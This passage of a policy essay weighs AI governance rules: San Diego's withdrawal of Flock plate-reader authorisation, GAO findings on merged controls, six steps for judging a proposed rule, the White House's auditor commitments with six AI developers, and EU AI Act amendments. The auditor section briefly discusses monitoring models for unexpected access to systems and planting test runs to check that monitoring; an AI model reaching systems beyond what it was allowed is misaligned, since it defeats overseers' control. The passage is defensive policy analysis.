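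The ordinance has nevertheless had at least one large effect. Only one technology had completed the process by 2024, a police network of cameras and licence plate readers. The law requires the council to review its authorisations each year, and in November 2026 the council used that review to withdraw authorisation for the plate readers, which are supplied by Flock. It also voted 5 to 2 to withdraw authorisation for the police's "smart streetlight" cameras, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). Balc (2026), in *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*, described the vote as a challenge to the Flock contract. The mayor can veto such a decision, as Bowen (2026) noted in October in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*.

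The vote shows what a review can do when it has a fixed date and an authority that can say no. It does not prove that the review found a hidden fault, because opponents had campaigned publicly against the cameras for years. San Diego might have got more from the ordinance by starting with the 20 or 30 most intrusive technologies and leaving out search engines.

A federal AI system normally needs a security authorisation before it runs, as well as any privacy assessment and the minimum practices for high-impact AI. GAO surveyed agencies before those AI practices existed, so its results don't measure how much time the combination takes. They do show that merging rules creates work of its own. In September 2020 the government's standards institute, NIST, combined its privacy and security controls into one catalogue, and 16 of the 24 agencies had difficulty with the change. NASA had to learn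 the new controls and move its existing plans over to them. The US Agency for International Development worked from a spreadsheet while it waited for guidance on checking the new controls, which NIST published 16 months after the catalogue.

### Six steps before adding a rule

The steps below apply to a proposed rule, and most of them also apply to a proposal to merge or repeal one.

| Step | How failure shows |
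|---|---|
| Name the failure that the rule should catch | Supporters cannot point to a past case that the rule would have stopped |
| Find the weak link in the chain | Completion rates rise, but agencies change or stop no more systems |
| Check whether an existing rule could carry the question | Staff paste the same answer into two forms |
| Name an owner with the power to stop the system | Warnings sit in the file without a written reply |
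| Plan an outside check of a sample | The agency chooses the sample, or the checkers find many faults that the agency missed |
| Set a date to review or repeal the rule | The date passes and nobody has counted what the rule caught |

Suppose a newspaper reports that a tool for ranking disability claims has been pushing claims from people with mental illness to the back of the queue. A legislator then proposes requiring a "fairness statement" for every AI system in government. The proposal is popular and hard to vote against.

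The failure was that a ranking tool delayed valid claims from one group and nobody at the agency noticed for a year. A comparison of waiting times by type of disability would have caught this, but a statement about fairness would not have, because the programme's staff believed the tool was fair. Describing the failure this specifically also shows that the rule need not cover a tool that forecasts demand for office heating.

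The next step is to find where the process failed, from listing a system to acting on a finding. If the agency never listed the tool, a fairness statement would miss it too, and the money should go on searching contracts. If the agency listed the tool but rated it low-risk, the rating test needs attention. If a reviewer saw the delays and the programme ignored the warning, a better form would improve the warning but would not make the programme act on it. An agency can find where its process fails by tracing five or ten known failures back through its files, which takes much less work than requiring a form for every system.

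If the assessment is the weak point, the legislator could add the waiting-time comparison to the AI impact assessment that the agency must already complete. The comparison could also go in the security authorisation, since a system often can't launch without that authorisation. But the reviewer has to understand the answer, and a security specialist will probably accept any answer to a question about disability claims. GAO found that only 12 of the 24 agencies had fully defined what their privacy officials do when the agency authorises a system that holds personal data, and four had not defined it at all.

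Merging can also go too far. Two forms that share half their questions may have different readers, such as a privacy lawyer who needs to know who receives the data and a statistician who needs to know how the developers chose the training cases. The agency could keep one set of shared facts and let each reviewer ask separate questions, which saves the programme's time without removing a reviewer. The agency should also count the burden of making the change, which fell on 16 agencies in the NIST case.

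The fourth step guards against each extra signature spreading accountability across more people. The agency has to name someone who can suspend the ranking tool, and that person has to respond to the comparison in writing. If the waiting times differ by more than an agreed amount, the official must either suspend the tool or explain why not. Agreeing on the amount beforehand matters because almost any gap will seem to have a good explanation afterwards. The amount should also allow for chance, which can produce large gaps when only a few dozen people in a group have applied.

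For the outside check, the invented oversight office could draw 20 of its 270 quickly reviewed systems at random and spend 20 more hours on each. This would take 400 hours and shorten the long reviews from 132 hours each to about 119. If the sorting had wrongly put six harmful systems in the quick group, the sample would include at least one of them 37 percent of the time. With 18 harmful systems, the chance would be about 76 percent. Even if 20 hours were always enough to see the harm, finding no harmful systems in the sample would be weak evidence that the sorting worked well, but finding two or three would be a good reason to redo it. Someone outside the programme must draw the sample, or the agency will tend to offer the systems it is proud of.

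The last step works only if the rule's authors decide in advance what to count. They could have the rule expire after three years unless the agency shows how many systems it changed because of the comparison, how many of those changes no other check would have prompted, and how many hours the comparison took. An expiry date makes the rule's defenders justify keeping it, which is fair for a rule that takes up every programme's time. It is less fair for a rule meant to prevent rare disasters, because three years without an incident are weak evidence about a danger that might appear once in twenty years. For those rules, the agency should plant test cases and count how many its reviewers catch.

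A government that wants to repeal a rule could run a trial by suspending the rule for a year in a randomly chosen half of its agencies and testing a sample of systems in both halves. One office with 30 harmful systems could not learn much this way, because the difference between finding six in one half and four in the other could easily be chance. The trial would need many agencies that agree on what counts as a harmful system.

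### Six companies and their auditors

The White House has recently obtained new commitments from companies whose models agencies use. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, several leading AI developers signed a plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". On December 3 the White House and six companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on dates. By December 31 each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and must announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

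The commitments do better on the first step than many government forms. The planned controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Someone can recognise such access and test for it. The auditor's task of monitoring model safety is much vaguer, and two auditors could in good faith interpret it very differently.

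It is less clear that a shortage of auditors is the main problem. Anthropic already gives METR a great deal of access, but METR was limited in what it could publish from its last review. If that is the usual obstacle, another auditor under the same limits will add little. The published dates are also for having teams, contracts and standards in place, which is the weakest kind of evidence that oversight finds anything. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

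None of the reported commitments gives the internal team or the auditor the power to stop a model. The board committee could probably order a halt, but it will see only what the team and the auditor bring to it. Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor, the same arrangement that raised doubts about auditors' independence under New York's hiring law.

These gaps are easier to fix now than after the first audits. The companies could agree on a date for a first public report, including the number of problems the auditor found that the internal team had missed. Each auditor could secretly plant a few runs in which a model reaches a system it should not, and publish how many the company's monitoring caught. The White House could use those two numbers to decide at the end of 2027 whether to keep the commitments. Without something like this, the companies will be able to report complete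 compliance in January, and nobody will know whether the auditors are useful.

Still, this requirement is cheap for companies of this size, and an auditor with good access may find something in the first month. Reviewers' time is less of a concern than in government because the companies can pay for more of it, but few people can audit such models, and six companies will be looking for them at once.

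### The European Union's simplification

The EU's 2026 amendments to its AI Act were meant to reduce the burden of rules that had mostly not yet begun to apply. They included a delay and a proposed repeal, and the steps lead to different judgments of the two.

The delay gives regulators and companies 16 more months before the main high-risk duties begin. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. That is a good reason to wait, since officials who assess a system before they know the standard may have to do the work twice. But the delay itself does not shorten any form or add reviewers. It will have helped if regulators use the time to finish the standards and the template for rights assessments, and to hire people who can judge the results. American agencies had a year's notice of the April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI, and several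 still missed it.

The Council and the Parliament rejected the proposal to repeal the duty to register systems that providers exempt under Article 6. By the tests above, they were right. The duty addresses a specific failure, in which a provider exempts a system that does influence decisions about people. Providers' ratings of their own systems are also likely to be unreliable, given how often American agencies have argued their systems out of the equivalent category. Registration adds little work, because the provider must write down its reasons anyway. Without the database, a regulator entitled to see those reasons would not know which providers to ask.

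The duty still needs someone to read the entries. A national regulator could sample 50 exempted systems a year, ask the providers for their reasons and test a few of the systems. If nearly all the exemptions prove justified over two or three years of checks, the EU could drop the duty with some confidence.

The delay to the rights assessments leaves time to compare public bodies that do them early with those that wait. Some bodies, particularly in the Netherlands, already have a template and can use it before December 2027. If the early users change more of their systems before launch than similar bodies that wait, the assessment probably helps, although bodies that volunteer may be more careful to begin with.
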